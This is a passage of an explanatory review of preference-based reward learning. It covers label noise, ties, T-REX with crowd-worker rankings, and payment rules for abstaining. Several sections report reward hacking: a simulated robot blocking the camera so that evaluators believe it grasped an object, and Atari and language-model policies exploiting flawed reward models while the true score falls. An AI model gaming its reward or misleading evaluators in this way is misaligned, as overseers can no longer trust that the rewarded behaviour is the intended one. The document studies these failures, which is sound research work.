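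A "tie" counts as half a vote for each clip, so it pulls the reward gap between them towards zero. If the reward model puts clip A ahead by 2, for example, a tie narrows the gap with a gradient of 0.38. "Can't tell" leaves the gap as it is, because the database omits the pair. A confused contractor who clicks "tie" on two clips of different quality therefore trains the model to rate them as equal. The instructions reserved "tie" for clips that looked about the same and "can't tell" for clips the contractor didn't understand, and asked Atari contractors to use "can't tell" only when truly confused. For a task in which a cart balances a pendulum, the instructions told contractors to expect plenty of ties, when the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and plenty of "can't tell" answers, when it was off the screen.

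Christiano and colleagues thought ties were informative as long as they weren't too common. In games where points are rare, two clips often both earn nothing, and the synthetic labeller in the 2017 experiments called these pairs equal. Such a tie trains the reward model to ignore whatever else differs between the clips, such as where the character is standing. Lee and colleagues later built one synthetic labeller that declared a tie when the two rewards were close, and another that skipped pairs in which neither clip showed much of the desired behaviour. On a task with a walking four-legged robot, both produced better policies than a labeller that always picked the clip with more reward.

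### The 10% allowance for random answers

The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people almost never choose the worse clip when the gap is large, with an error rate of 0.03% at a gap of 8. But people also hit the wrong button on easy pairs, and Christiano and colleagues argued that this error rate does not fall to zero however obvious the answer is. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, similarly distinguishes a synthetic labeller that errs mainly on close pairs from one that errs just as often on easy ones.

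The 2017 system therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those guesses favour A, so if P is the reward model's probability that the person prefers A, the probability that the database records A is

0.9P + 0.05.

Training uses this number in place of P, which is the earlier correction for a known flip rate, with e = 0.05.

With the allowance, the prediction stays between 5% and 95%, so the loss on one label is at most −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The allowance mostly discounts labels that contradict a confident prediction. If the contractor picks B when the model scores A higher by 4, the allowance reduces the gradient from 0.98 to 0.24, compared with a reduction from 0.73 to 0.61 when A is higher by only 1.

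Label smoothing, a common machine learning technique, resembles the allowance but works differently. It might store each choice as 0.95 instead of 1. Lee and colleagues found that smoothing was not effective against wrong labels, perhaps because it further shrinks the estimated gap between clips. With 5% of labels flipped, ordinary fitting reduces a true gap of 4 to 2.65. Smoothing reduces it to about 2.1, while the allowance restores it to 4.

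### People compared with a synthetic labeller

Christiano and colleagues trained policies on 700 human answers for each robot task and compared them with policies trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic answers, which always favoured the clip with more reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On Atari, the team used 5,500 human answers per game. In most games, these worked as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic answers (40% fewer).

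The paper offers three possible reasons for the shortfall on Atari: contractors made mistakes, different contractors labelling the same run judged inconsistently, and contractors worked at uneven rates. Labels that arrive in a burst all come from the same brief stretch of training, so they cover few of the situations the policy meets. Better scheduling could fix that without making any label more accurate.

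Christiano and colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributed, but the effect of mistakes can be roughly estimated. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that a label with flip rate e is worth about (1 − 2e)² of a clean one. At a flip rate of 11%, 5,500 human labels would be worth about 3,300 clean ones. The 2018 experiments found mistake rates of 5 to 10%, which would reduce a label's value by 19 to 36%. Mistakes could therefore explain between about half and nearly all of the 40% shortfall.

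A small difference between the human and synthetic results on any one task could easily be luck, because the team ran each human experiment only once. The synthetic results average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. An author, not a contractor, also labelled two of the robot tasks.

On Q\*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks, the policy trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, although synthetic labels eventually brought it close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short Q\*bert clips are confusing. Longer clips might have helped. In the team's tests, a longer clip was more useful than a short one but less useful per frame, so they chose the shortest length at which contractors no longer spent most of their time working out what was going on. A blog post about the same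 work, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), lists Breakout as a failure too.

People did better than the synthetic labeller on Ant, a four-legged robot that has to move to the right. The instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which was a useful first step towards walking. Human labels also helped in Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking. A policy that starts with random moves rarely overtakes anyone, so the score gives it little to learn from. Contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting policy beat one trained by the same algorithm on the actual score. Two clips without overtaking are equal by the score, so some of these helpful preferences would count as labelling errors.

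Contractors can also prefer something that only looks like progress. OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators. The evaluators probably shared this error, so a majority vote would not have removed it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

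### Mistakes and different goals

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to find out why human labels sometimes do worse than synthetic ones. They used nine games, including some in which a program can play for a very long time without scoring. The policy first imitated recordings of an expert player, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. The contractors had no experience of reinforcement learning and, as in 2017, judged only what was visible in the clips. Training on their labels worked better than training on synthetic ones in BeamRider, clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about as well in most of the other games.

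A policy trained on human labels can score badly because the reward model fits the labels poorly, because the policy fails to earn the learned reward, because the contractor mislabels pairs, or because the contractor wants something other than a high score. The first two problems can also occur with synthetic labels. To separate mislabelling from a different goal, Ibarz and colleagues made the synthetic labeller err at various rates and measured the final scores. Error rates of 5 to 10%, which they had observed among their contractors, had little effect in most games but seriously lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge. Mislabelling can therefore explain part of the poor result with human labels in that game, but probably not the poor results in Pong and Breakout.

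Points are rare in the treasure-hunting game Montezuma's Revenge, so most pairs of clips are ties and few labels carry information about what earns points. This could make mistakes unusually harmful. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pairs are true ties, and that a contractor errs on 10% of all pairs, reversing the answer when one clip is better and picking a side at random when the clips are equal. The data then contain 90 correct preferences, 10 reversed ones and 90 random ones. Fewer than half of the recorded preferences are correct, even though the contractor answered 90% of the pairs correctly.

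Ibarz and colleagues kept the error allowance of 0.9P + 0.05, whose 5% flip rate matches the lower end of the mistake rates they observed. If all the mistakes were uniform flips, the upper end would correspond to 0.8P + 0.1, or a 20% chance of a random answer. Some mistakes probably came from confusing nearly equal clips, which the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for, so the smaller allowance may have been about right.

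The experiment with added errors shows how much damage scattered mistakes do, but real mistakes have more of a pattern. For example, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates non-expert labellers who err more often when two clips are similar. These mistakes should do less damage than the same number spread over all pairs, while mistakes that come from a consistent misunderstanding should do more.

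The 5 to 10% figure is not typical of every task. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human labels for a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The labels contradicted the true reward on 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in another. Random guessing would give about 50%, so some labelers probably used a criterion that conflicts with the reward.

A conflict of this sort explains the results in Pong and Breakout. Ibarz and colleagues found that the human labels favored hitting the ball over scoring points. Under the learned reward, the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. The labels were reasonable, since many 1.7-second clips contain a hit and no point, and the 2017 guide for Breakout listed hitting the ball as good play. Other contractors with the same clips and instructions might well have given the same answers,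 but longer clips or a clearer guide might have changed them.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the human penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the policy became passive. The human also preferred clips in which the character seemed to explore in particular directions, presumably to encourage exploration. These labels instead created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the policy kept repeating the same fruitless behaviour.

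Yet rewarding partial progress had worked well in Enduro. The difference may be that a Pong policy can keep collecting the partial reward for hitting the ball without ever scoring, while a car in Enduro that keeps gaining on the cars ahead eventually passes them.

Some gaps between the labels and the score did not matter. In Q\*bert, human labels did not distinguish clips in which the character covered one tile from clips in which it covered two, but the learned reward still followed the score well over 1,000 steps of play. In Enduro, even the reward model trained on synthetic labels got many close pairs wrong, because the score rises continuously with the car's speed and very similar clips can differ by a point. The model still learned to penalize crashes, and the policy played well.

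The synthetic labels also had a weakness. A labeller that never errs gives the same answer whether the rewards are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100, so the reward model can't use disagreement between labels to estimate the size of the gap. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the model can learn the difference only if it happens to see comparisons with clips of intermediate reward. In the submarine game Seaquest, the preferences didn't convey how much more collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface was worth than shooting enemies.

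### Frozen and updated reward models

In both experiments, contractors kept labelling new clips while the policy trained. Christiano and colleagues also tested training with synthetic labels gathered only at the beginning. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Leike and colleagues explain that a policy keeps reaching situations on which the reward model has had no feedback. The model has to extrapolate there, and if the reward it predicts is too high, the policy learns to seek those situations out.

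In a harder test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the end of their most successful run on each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly, and its predicted reward rose while its actual score collapsed. These reward models had learned from synthetic labels without added errors, so correct labels do not prevent a policy from exploiting a reward model's errors.

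Fresh labels can repair such a flaw. Once the policy starts to exploit it, clips of the exploit appear among the pairs to label, the labeller ranks them low, and the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues found that when labelling continued, the score sometimes fell as the predicted reward rose, but only temporarily. These episodes were more common when labels were noisy, which suggests that contractors' mistakes delay the repair even if they don't cause the flaw.

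Updating the reward model helps language models too, though less completely. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model in four rounds, each time collecting labels on the latest policy's answers and training a new reward model. A much larger reward model replaced the human labeller and measured the true quality of the answers. In the first round, quality collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round it no longer collapsed, but the policy still exploited the reward model somewhat in every version of the method they used, and the gains shrank after the third round.

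In that study, Wolf and colleagues found that keeping the labels from every round worked better than training on only the newest ones. The 2018 Atari system kept all its labels, whereas the 2017 system used only the latest 3,000 on Atari. They also found that a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover under the next, and that restarting the policy from its original state each round was more reliable. The Atari policies had recovered without a restart, but language-model policies may not.

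Many developers still train against a fixed reward model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a shift towards updating the reward model and the policy together, because a fixed model becomes easier to exploit as the policy changes. But fresh human labels cost money at every update. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, collects no new labels and uses a ready-made reward model. Training against the reward model comes last, so that the policy has less time to exploit its mistakes.

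## Mechanical Turk workers ranking Atari play, 2019

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, collected labels differently from the two earlier Atari teams. They showed Mechanical Turk workers recordings of whole games and asked for six opinions on each comparison. They needed only 66 comparisons per Atari game and collected all the labels before training began. Because they also had the real scores, they could report, for the same eight games, how many majority labels were right and how well a policy trained on them played.

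### Twelve recordings and one reward network

Trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX) is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, or examples of behaviour. Most such methods look for a reward under which the demonstrator appears close to optimal, so the policy rarely outplays the demonstrator. T-REX instead fits a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. If games in which more enemy ships are destroyed rank higher, the fitted reward can favour destroying more ships than in any demonstration.

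Brown and colleagues took their main demonstrations from programs rather than human players. For each game, they trained a program on the real score by ordinary reinforcement learning, saved copies during training, and had twelve of the copies play one full game each. The play ranged from poor to mediocre. In Breakout, for example, the recordings averaged 14.5 points and the best reached 32.

Twelve recordings make only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network, so T-REX trains on clips cut from the recordings. For most games, Brown and colleagues sampled 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long, and labelled each pair according to the ranking of the two recordings it came from. The reward network takes four frames at a time, with the score and number of lives blanked out, and outputs one number. Training minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the sum of these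 outputs over each clip. The reward network then stays fixed while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses it to train a policy for 50 million frames.

Giving a clip the label of its whole game introduces errors even when the ranking is perfect, because a good game has bad stretches. If the clip from the better game is the better clip 75% of the time, a perfect ranking makes 75% of the clip labels right. If 20% of the game labels are also wrong, that figure drops to 65% (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). With 6,000 clip pairs and fewer than 60 game labels, each game label is used for more than a hundred training comparisons, so a single wrong majority vote reverses the winning game in all of them.

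Brown and colleagues also required the clip from the higher-ranked game to start no earlier in its game than the clip from the lower-ranked one. They found that this worked better than choosing clips at random, probably because it avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the start of a good one and encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses.

The timing rule may also have protected the method from wrong labels, though Brown and colleagues don't discuss this. The rule takes the later-starting clip from whichever game the workers picked, even if they picked wrongly. Even if every label were random, the later clip would tend to be the preferred one, and the network could reduce its loss by scoring late frames above early ones. In Breakout, bricks disappear as play goes on, so a reward for frames that look late would favour a wall with fewer bricks, which is close to what the score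 measures.

With true rankings, T-REX policies beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. They also outscored the 2018 Atari system's policies in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, even though that system had about 3,400 labels and much better demonstrations. They scored lower than the 2018 policies in four other games. In Space Invaders, the learned reward was highest on a screen with every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved.

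### How the workers voted

Each worker saw two recordings side by side, with a short description of the game's goal, and chose the better performance or answered "Not Sure". Brown and colleagues collected six answers per pair and kept the most common one. They dropped the pair if the top answers tied or "Not Sure" came first. They expected these labels to be a worst case for accuracy, since the workers had not produced the demonstrations and some might click at random to finish the task.

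Twelve demonstrations make 66 distinct pairs, and Brown and colleagues give that number of comparisons in one part of the paper. Elsewhere they describe taking "all 132 possible sequences of two videos", which is 12 × 11 and counts each pair twice, once in each order. The training data contained between 54 and 59 labels per game, so the voting rule dropped between 7 and 12 of the 66 pairs. A total of 132 is hard to believe, because the rule would then have dropped more than half the pairs in every game, even in Breakout, where 88% of the remaining labels were right.

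Six answers on each of 66 pairs make 396 answers per game, compared with the 5,500 per game that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. However, the Mechanical Turk workers had to judge longer recordings. Brown and colleagues blanked out the score for the reward network but do not mention whether workers could see it. If workers could see the score, many of their mistakes are difficult to explain. Otherwise, they had to judge a whole game from memory.

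### Label accuracy and policy scores

These are the results for all eight games. The policy scores are averages over 30 games, using the best of three training runs.

| Game | Labels kept (of 66) | Label accuracy | Best demonstration | Policy, human rankings | Policy, true rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 59 | 88.1% | 32 | 253.2 | 221.3 |
| Space Invaders | 59 | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005.3 | 1,032.5 |
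| Seaquest | 56 | 80.4% | 600 | 655.3 | 747.3 |
| Pong | 54 | 79.6% | −6 | −13.0 | −2.0 |
| Hero | 58 | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Q\*bert | 58 | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,345.8 |
| Beam Rider | 54 | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457.2 | 3,335.7 |
| Enduro | 58 | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 586.8 |

Over all eight games, 347 of the 456 majority labels were right, or 76%. The paper's main text gives a range of 63% to 88%, which leaves out Enduro at 58.6%. Brown's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeats both the range and the table that contradicts it. Enduro has the least accurate labels and is the game in which human labels did the most damage, so someone who read only the main text could conclude that the worst labels in the study still produced a good policy.

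Policies trained on human labels beat the best demonstration in Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Beam Rider, though by only 9% in Seaquest. Brown and colleagues call it surprising that so many policies were good despite the noise, and attribute the failure in Enduro to labels that were too noisy.

The policy trained on true rankings is a better baseline for measuring how much the workers' mistakes lowered scores than the best demonstration, which is a natural target for T-REX. Compared with that baseline, training on human labels eliminated nearly the whole score in Enduro and reduced it by 11 points in Pong (where scores run from −21 to 21) and by 12% in Seaquest. It made little difference in Space Invaders, Breakout and Beam Rider. In Hero, the baseline policy scored zero, so there was no score to reduce.

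No accuracy threshold separates the games where training succeeded from those where it failed. Training succeeded in Beam Rider with labels that were 63.0% accurate, but failed in Hero and Pong with labels that were 77.6% and 79.6% accurate. It did succeed in all three of the games with the most accurate labels.

### How much of the success came from the labels

Some of these games reward a player for staying alive, and T-REX has a built-in bonus for survival. Before training the policy, Brown and colleagues passed the learned reward through a logistic function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. They did this to keep rewards on a manageable scale, but it also means that no frame can have a negative reward. If the network scores a frame at −1, the policy receives 0.27, so a hundred such frames add up to 27 instead of −100. Staying alive longer therefore increases the total reward even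 when the network gives the extra frames low scores.

A follow-up paper tested how far survival alone can go. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced D-REX, a version of T-REX that produces its own rankings by adding random moves to an imitation of the demonstrator. As a control, they trained policies on a reward of +1 for every time step, which uses no labels at all. The control did not include Hero. Here are its scores beside those from the Mechanical Turk experiment:

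| Game | Best T-REX demonstration | +1 per time step, no labels | Human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 68.9 | 253.2 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 624 | 1,005.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 1 | 655.3 |
| Pong | −6 | −5.3 | −13.0 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 17,073.8 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,583.5 | 3,457.2 |
| Enduro | 84 | 0 | 0.03 |

The survival reward also beats the best T-REX demonstration in five games, with Pong in place of Seaquest. The two experiments differ in details such as the number of test games, so small differences between their scores mean little. In Beam Rider, though, rewarding survival produced a much higher score than either human or true rankings. A policy's success in Beam Rider with 63% accurate labels therefore can't show that such labels are good enough, because a policy can do well in that game without any labels.

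In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, a player who does nothing can keep the game going indefinitely, so a survival bonus does not encourage overtaking. That incentive has to come from the reward network, which can learn it only from the labels. This difference explains the contrast between Beam Rider and Enduro better than the gap of four percentage points in label accuracy does.

Q\*bert is also poor evidence. Brown and colleagues found that the policy trained on true rankings had learned to collect points repeatedly by luring the enemy Coily off the edge of the pyramid, which never happened in the demonstrations. Another version of *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* adds that this policy scored highly without clearing any levels. The learned reward for Q\*bert tracked the real score poorly. The score of 66,082 with human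 labels, twice the score with true rankings, probably reflects how fully one training run exploited a similar trick.

Human rankings clearly beat the survival reward in the remaining three games, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, where labels were 80% to 88% accurate. Seaquest is the most convincing case, since survival alone earned a single point. In Breakout, the timing rule may explain some of the improvement. A run with shuffled labels would show how much the network learned from the workers and how much from the order of the clips, but Brown and colleagues report no such run.

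### The failures in Hero and Pong

In Hero, the player moves through a maze, blows up walls and rescues people. The best demonstration scored 13,235, but the policy scored 0 when trained with true rankings and 2.5 when trained with human ones. The workers' mistakes can't explain the failure, since the policy also failed with true rankings. Brown and colleagues attribute it to the game's complexity and a learned reward that extrapolated poorly beyond the demonstrations.

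Other maze games gave similar results. When Brown and colleagues ran T-REX on correctly ranked recordings of novice human players, it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best recording scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pac-Man, where the best scored 1,360. Ibarz and colleagues had also seen policies trained on a frozen reward model collapse in Hero.

Accurate predictions on a fixed set of comparisons don't guarantee a usable reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to scratch a person's itch. Their learned reward picked the better behaviour in 92.8% of unseen pairs, but the policy trained on it succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 97% for the policy trained on the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a theoretical example,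 a one-step problem with a finite dataset on which every reward that best fits the T-REX objective is poor.

The Pong results are harder to interpret. The policy trained on true rankings lost by 2 points on average, and the one trained on human rankings lost by 13. That is worse than the best demonstration (−6) but a little better than the average one (−15.6). The human labels were nearly as accurate as those for Seaquest (43 of 54 correct, against 45 of 56), yet the Seaquest policy kept 88% of its score when trained on human rankings.

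Which pairs the workers mislabelled may explain the difference. Both games had 12 demonstrations and 11 wrong labels. The workers could have made 11 mistakes by ranking the worst demonstration above each of the other 11. They could also have made them by mixing up all 11 pairs of neighbours in the true ranking, which would do little damage. Brown and colleagues do not report which pairs the workers got wrong.

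Pong's learned reward was also fragile with true rankings. Brown and colleagues found that it overfitted to the demonstrations and favoured long games without a clear win or loss. A policy trained on the simple survival reward scored −5.3. Human labels may have disrupted a reward that worked mainly by encouraging long rallies, but a single reported score per condition is weak evidence for any explanation.

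### Was anyone better than chance at Enduro?

The workers' majority was right on 34 of the 58 Enduro pairs that survived. Coin tosses would get at least 34 right about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying accuracy is about 46% to 70%, so the data are consistent with both workers who learned nothing from the videos and workers who were moderately accurate.

Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the 58 pairs as independent trials when they all come from the same 12 recordings. Suppose every worker judged by something irrelevant to the score, such as how colourful the scenery was. Their answers would agree and form a consistent ranking, but any match with the true ranking would be due to chance. A random ranking of 12 items gets at least 58.6% of the 66 pairs right about 22% of the time.

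Beam Rider's labels were not clearly better. The majority was also right on 34 pairs, out of 54. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 4% of the time, and a random ranking about 12% of the time. Accuracy in the two games differs by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, so the table doesn't show that the minimum usable accuracy lies between 58.6% and 63.0%.

The reward network for Enduro was also trained differently from the other seven. Policies had failed to score any points when the network was trained on short clips, so Brown and colleagues used 2,000 pairs of whole games, keeping only every third, fourth, fifth or sixth frame, and trained the network for 10,000 steps instead of 30,000. The timing rule can't be applied to whole games, so if it gives some protection against wrong labels, the Enduro network didn't have that protection.

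Still, Enduro provides the study's clearest evidence that bad labels can ruin a policy. The same special training scored 586.8 with true rankings and 0.03 with human ones, and a policy can't score well in Enduro just by surviving. The result doesn't show how many wrong labels it takes to ruin a policy, because the accuracy of the human labels could be almost anywhere from chance to 70%.

### Too few ties

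The number of discarded pairs gives a hint about the kind of mistakes the workers made, because it is lower than it would be if all workers were equally accurate on every pair, erred independently and never answered "Not Sure". Under those assumptions, each worker in Enduro must be right about 53% of the time for six-vote majorities to be right 58.6% of the time, excluding ties. Six such workers would tie on 31% of pairs, or about 20 of 66. The rule discarded only 8, including any on which "Not Sure" won. For Beam Rider, the same calculation gives workers who are right 55% of the time and about 20 ties, but the rule discarded only 12 pairs.

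Real pairs differ in difficulty, so workers might be nearly unanimous on some and guess on others. This variation reduces the number of ties, but it can't explain the Enduro figures by itself. When six workers guess, 20 of the 64 equally likely vote patterns are ties and 22 give a majority for the worse game, a ratio of 10 ties to 11 wrong majorities. If workers do better than guessing, wrong majorities become rarer faster than ties do, so the ratio rises. As long as workers err independently and do at least as well as guessing on every pair, the 24 wrong majorities in Enduro should come with at least about 22 ties.

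Here is the same comparison for all eight games:

| Game | Wrong majority labels | Fewest ties expected | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Space Invaders | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Seaquest | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Pong | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Hero | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| Q\*bert | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Beam Rider | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Enduro | 24 | 22 | 8 |

In the first four games, the number of discarded pairs is close to the minimum. It falls moderately short in Hero, Q\*bert and Beam Rider, and far short in Enduro. A natural explanation is that workers tended to make the same mistake on some pairs. If 70% of workers are misled about a pair, a wrong majority is four times as likely as a tie, so 24 wrong majorities would come with only about 6 ties. The jury theorem implies that extra votes on such pairs would have made the labels worse.

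Brown and colleagues did not ask workers how they decided, so we can only guess how they might have shared a mistake in Enduro. For example, the dashboard displays the car's position in the race, and a worker who thought a higher number meant a better result would have been consistently wrong.

The "Not Sure" button weakens the inference because it changes how often votes tie. If one of the six workers presses it, five votes remain, and they can't split evenly between two games. If workers guess but each has about a 10% chance of pressing "Not Sure", the share of discarded pairs falls from 31% to 22%, or about 14 of 66. That is the lowest share possible if everyone presses the button at random and at the same rate. A result of 8 or fewer would then occur about one time in 25, which is weaker evidence for a game chosen as the most extreme of eight.

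Less random use of the "not sure" button could fully explain why there were so few ties. If exactly one of the six workers was unsure on most pairs, five votes would remain, and even pure guessing would produce hardly any ties. The individual votes would settle whether workers were guessing or making the same mistakes, since many 6–0 and 5–1 verdicts for the worse game would be strong evidence of shared error. Brown and colleagues report only the number of majority labels kept and their accuracy.

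### Adding mistakes to a robot's ranking

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with artificial mistakes. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling over, and ranked its nine worst demonstrations correctly. Then they repeatedly swapped randomly chosen neighbours in the ranking to produce different amounts of error, and trained nine policies at each level. Performance declined gradually, and they judged the method fairly robust to about 15% wrong pairs.

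Nine demonstrations make 36 pairs, so 15% is only about five wrong pairs. These errors are also mild, because each swap reverses one pair of neighbours and distant demonstrations change places only after many swaps. The worst demonstration can rank above the best only if at least 8 of the 36 pairs (22%) are wrong, so at 15% the ranking is still roughly right from top to bottom. A ranking also can't contain cycles, whereas majority votes can, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

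Crowd workers who make 15% errors could therefore do more harm than this test suggests if they misjudge pairs that are far apart. But four of the five successful Atari games had more than 15% wrong labels, so training can succeed above that error rate. Hopper also differs from the Atari games in that its reward averages five networks and adds a standard penalty for using the joints too forcefully, so less depends on any one network.

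Another test needed no workers because it ranked the demonstrations by the order in which the learning program had produced them. Programs mostly improve with practice, so later demonstrations are usually better. On the nine worst Hopper demonstrations, this ranking led to a policy that travelled 10.7 units, compared with 15.1 for the true ranking and 3.7 for the best demonstration. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the time-based ranking did slightly better than the true one at the same stage (51.4 against 46.9). A ranking with some mistakes can evidently be useful if it follows the true order overall.

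### The best of three runs

Each Atari score in the Mechanical Turk experiment comes from the best of three training runs that differ only in their random seed. Reinforcement learning results can vary a great deal from seed to seed, and taking the best score hides the bad runs. If the scores of different runs follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If each run has a one-in-three chance of success, the best of three succeeds 70% of the time.

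Brown and colleagues applied the same rule to human and true rankings, so it doesn't systematically favour either. But they report only one number per condition and no measure of the spread between runs, so small differences can't be interpreted. Scores with human labels were 14% higher than with true labels in Breakout and 4% higher in Beam Rider, but this doesn't show that labelling errors helped. The 12% loss in Seaquest could also be chance. The collapse in Enduro is harder to attribute to chance, because all three runs with human labels must have scored 0.03 or less.

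Choosing the best run also requires the real score, which was available in the experiment. A developer who buys crowd labels because no score exists could not tell this way which of three policies had worked.

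## Letting workers answer "not sure"

Workers in the 2019 Atari study could press "Not Sure" instead of guessing. Letting workers abstain can improve labels, because they often know which of their answers are weak and the buyer doesn't. It can also waste money, because the buyer pays workers to look at pairs they don't label. Whether it helps depends mostly on how the buyer pays for skipped questions and whether the workers who feel sure are the ones who are right.

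### Paying people to admit doubt

Crowd platforms usually pay per completed task. If only answers earn money, a worker with no idea still gains by guessing, and guessing takes less time than looking carefully. But Ding and Zhou (2016) point out in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* that if "not sure" pays the same as an answer, some workers will choose it every time. The buyer needs a payment rule under which answering pays better than choosing "not sure" only for a worker who is fairly sure.

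In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) derive such a rule. The buyer chooses T, the confidence above which workers should answer, and hides a few test questions with known answers in the task. The worker's bonus starts at a small amount. On each test question, a right answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero.

Suppose a worker thinks her answer is right with probability p. Answering multiplies her expected bonus by

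p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T,

and skipping multiplies it by 1, so answering pays exactly when p is greater than T. If her chances on different questions are independent, her expected bonus for the task is the starting amount times the product of these factors, and she does best by making each factor as large as she can. Because any question might be a test, she has the same reason to be honest on all of them.

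With only two possible answers, a guess is right half the time, so T must be above one half or nobody gains by skipping. In one of Shah and Zhou's tasks, workers judged whether photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge. T was 2/3, the bonus started at 5.9 cents, and there were three test questions. A comparison group had no skip button and earned 5 cents for each test question they got right. The expected bonuses work out as follows:

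| Worker's behaviour | 5 cents per right answer | Multiplying rule |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 7.5 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Answers everything, 60% sure | 9.0 cents | 4.3 cents |
| Skips everything | no skip button | 5.9 cents |
| Answers everything, 90% sure | 13.5 cents | 14.5 cents |
| Always right | 15.0 cents | 19.9 cents |

Shah and Zhou prove that cancelling the whole bonus for one mistake is the only rule that works if the buyer adds one mild condition: a worker who gets every attempted test question wrong receives only the minimum pay. Their proof starts from a worker whose confidence is exactly T. She must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so T times the pay for a right answer plus (1 − T) times the pay for a wrong one must equal the pay for a skip. Suppose a worker gets one test question wrong and skips the rest. By the condition, her bonus is zero. If she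 answers one of the skipped questions instead, the two possible bonuses must still average to zero, and since a bonus can't be negative, both are zero. Repeating this step shows that a single mistake always cancels the bonus. A right answer must therefore pay 1/T times as much as a skip.

A buyer who gives up the condition can add payments instead of multiplying them, giving a full share of the bonus for each right answer, a fraction T of a share for each skip and nothing for a mistake. Workers can still expect to earn the most by skipping honestly. But someone who guesses every answer on a two-choice task can expect half the maximum bonus, compared with an eighth under the multiplying rule with three test questions.

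But Shah and Zhou also prove that if a worker who skips everything earns no bonus, a worker who is unsure of everything will gain by answering something, so the requester has to pay some bonus even to a worker who skips every question.

The multiplying rule also makes pay a gamble. In a task on dog breeds, the bonus started at 0.78 cents and doubled with each correct answer to seven test questions, up to about a dollar. A worker who answers everything and is 90% sure each time has a 48% chance of the dollar and otherwise gets no bonus. People who dislike risk will therefore skip more often than the buyer intends. If a worker values a bonus in proportion to its square root, she will answer only when p exceeds √T, which raises the bridge task's threshold from 67% to 82%. Shah and Zhou reply that people who do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day can expect their wins and losses to average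 out, and they show how to adjust the rule for a known attitude to risk.

### Nine tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tried the rule in 2013 on nine tasks, which included identifying flags and transcribing blurred text and recorded speech. For each task, 35 workers used the conventional scheme, 35 had a skip button with the multiplying rule, and 35 also stated how confident they were. The skip button greatly reduced the share of attempted questions that workers got wrong, at a similar or lower total cost. Dengyong Zhou's slides on *Double or Nothing* report relative error reductions of 75% for bridges, 60% for dog breeds and 50% for transcribing text, with equal budgets. Workers answered "I don't know" to 20% to 25% of these questions.

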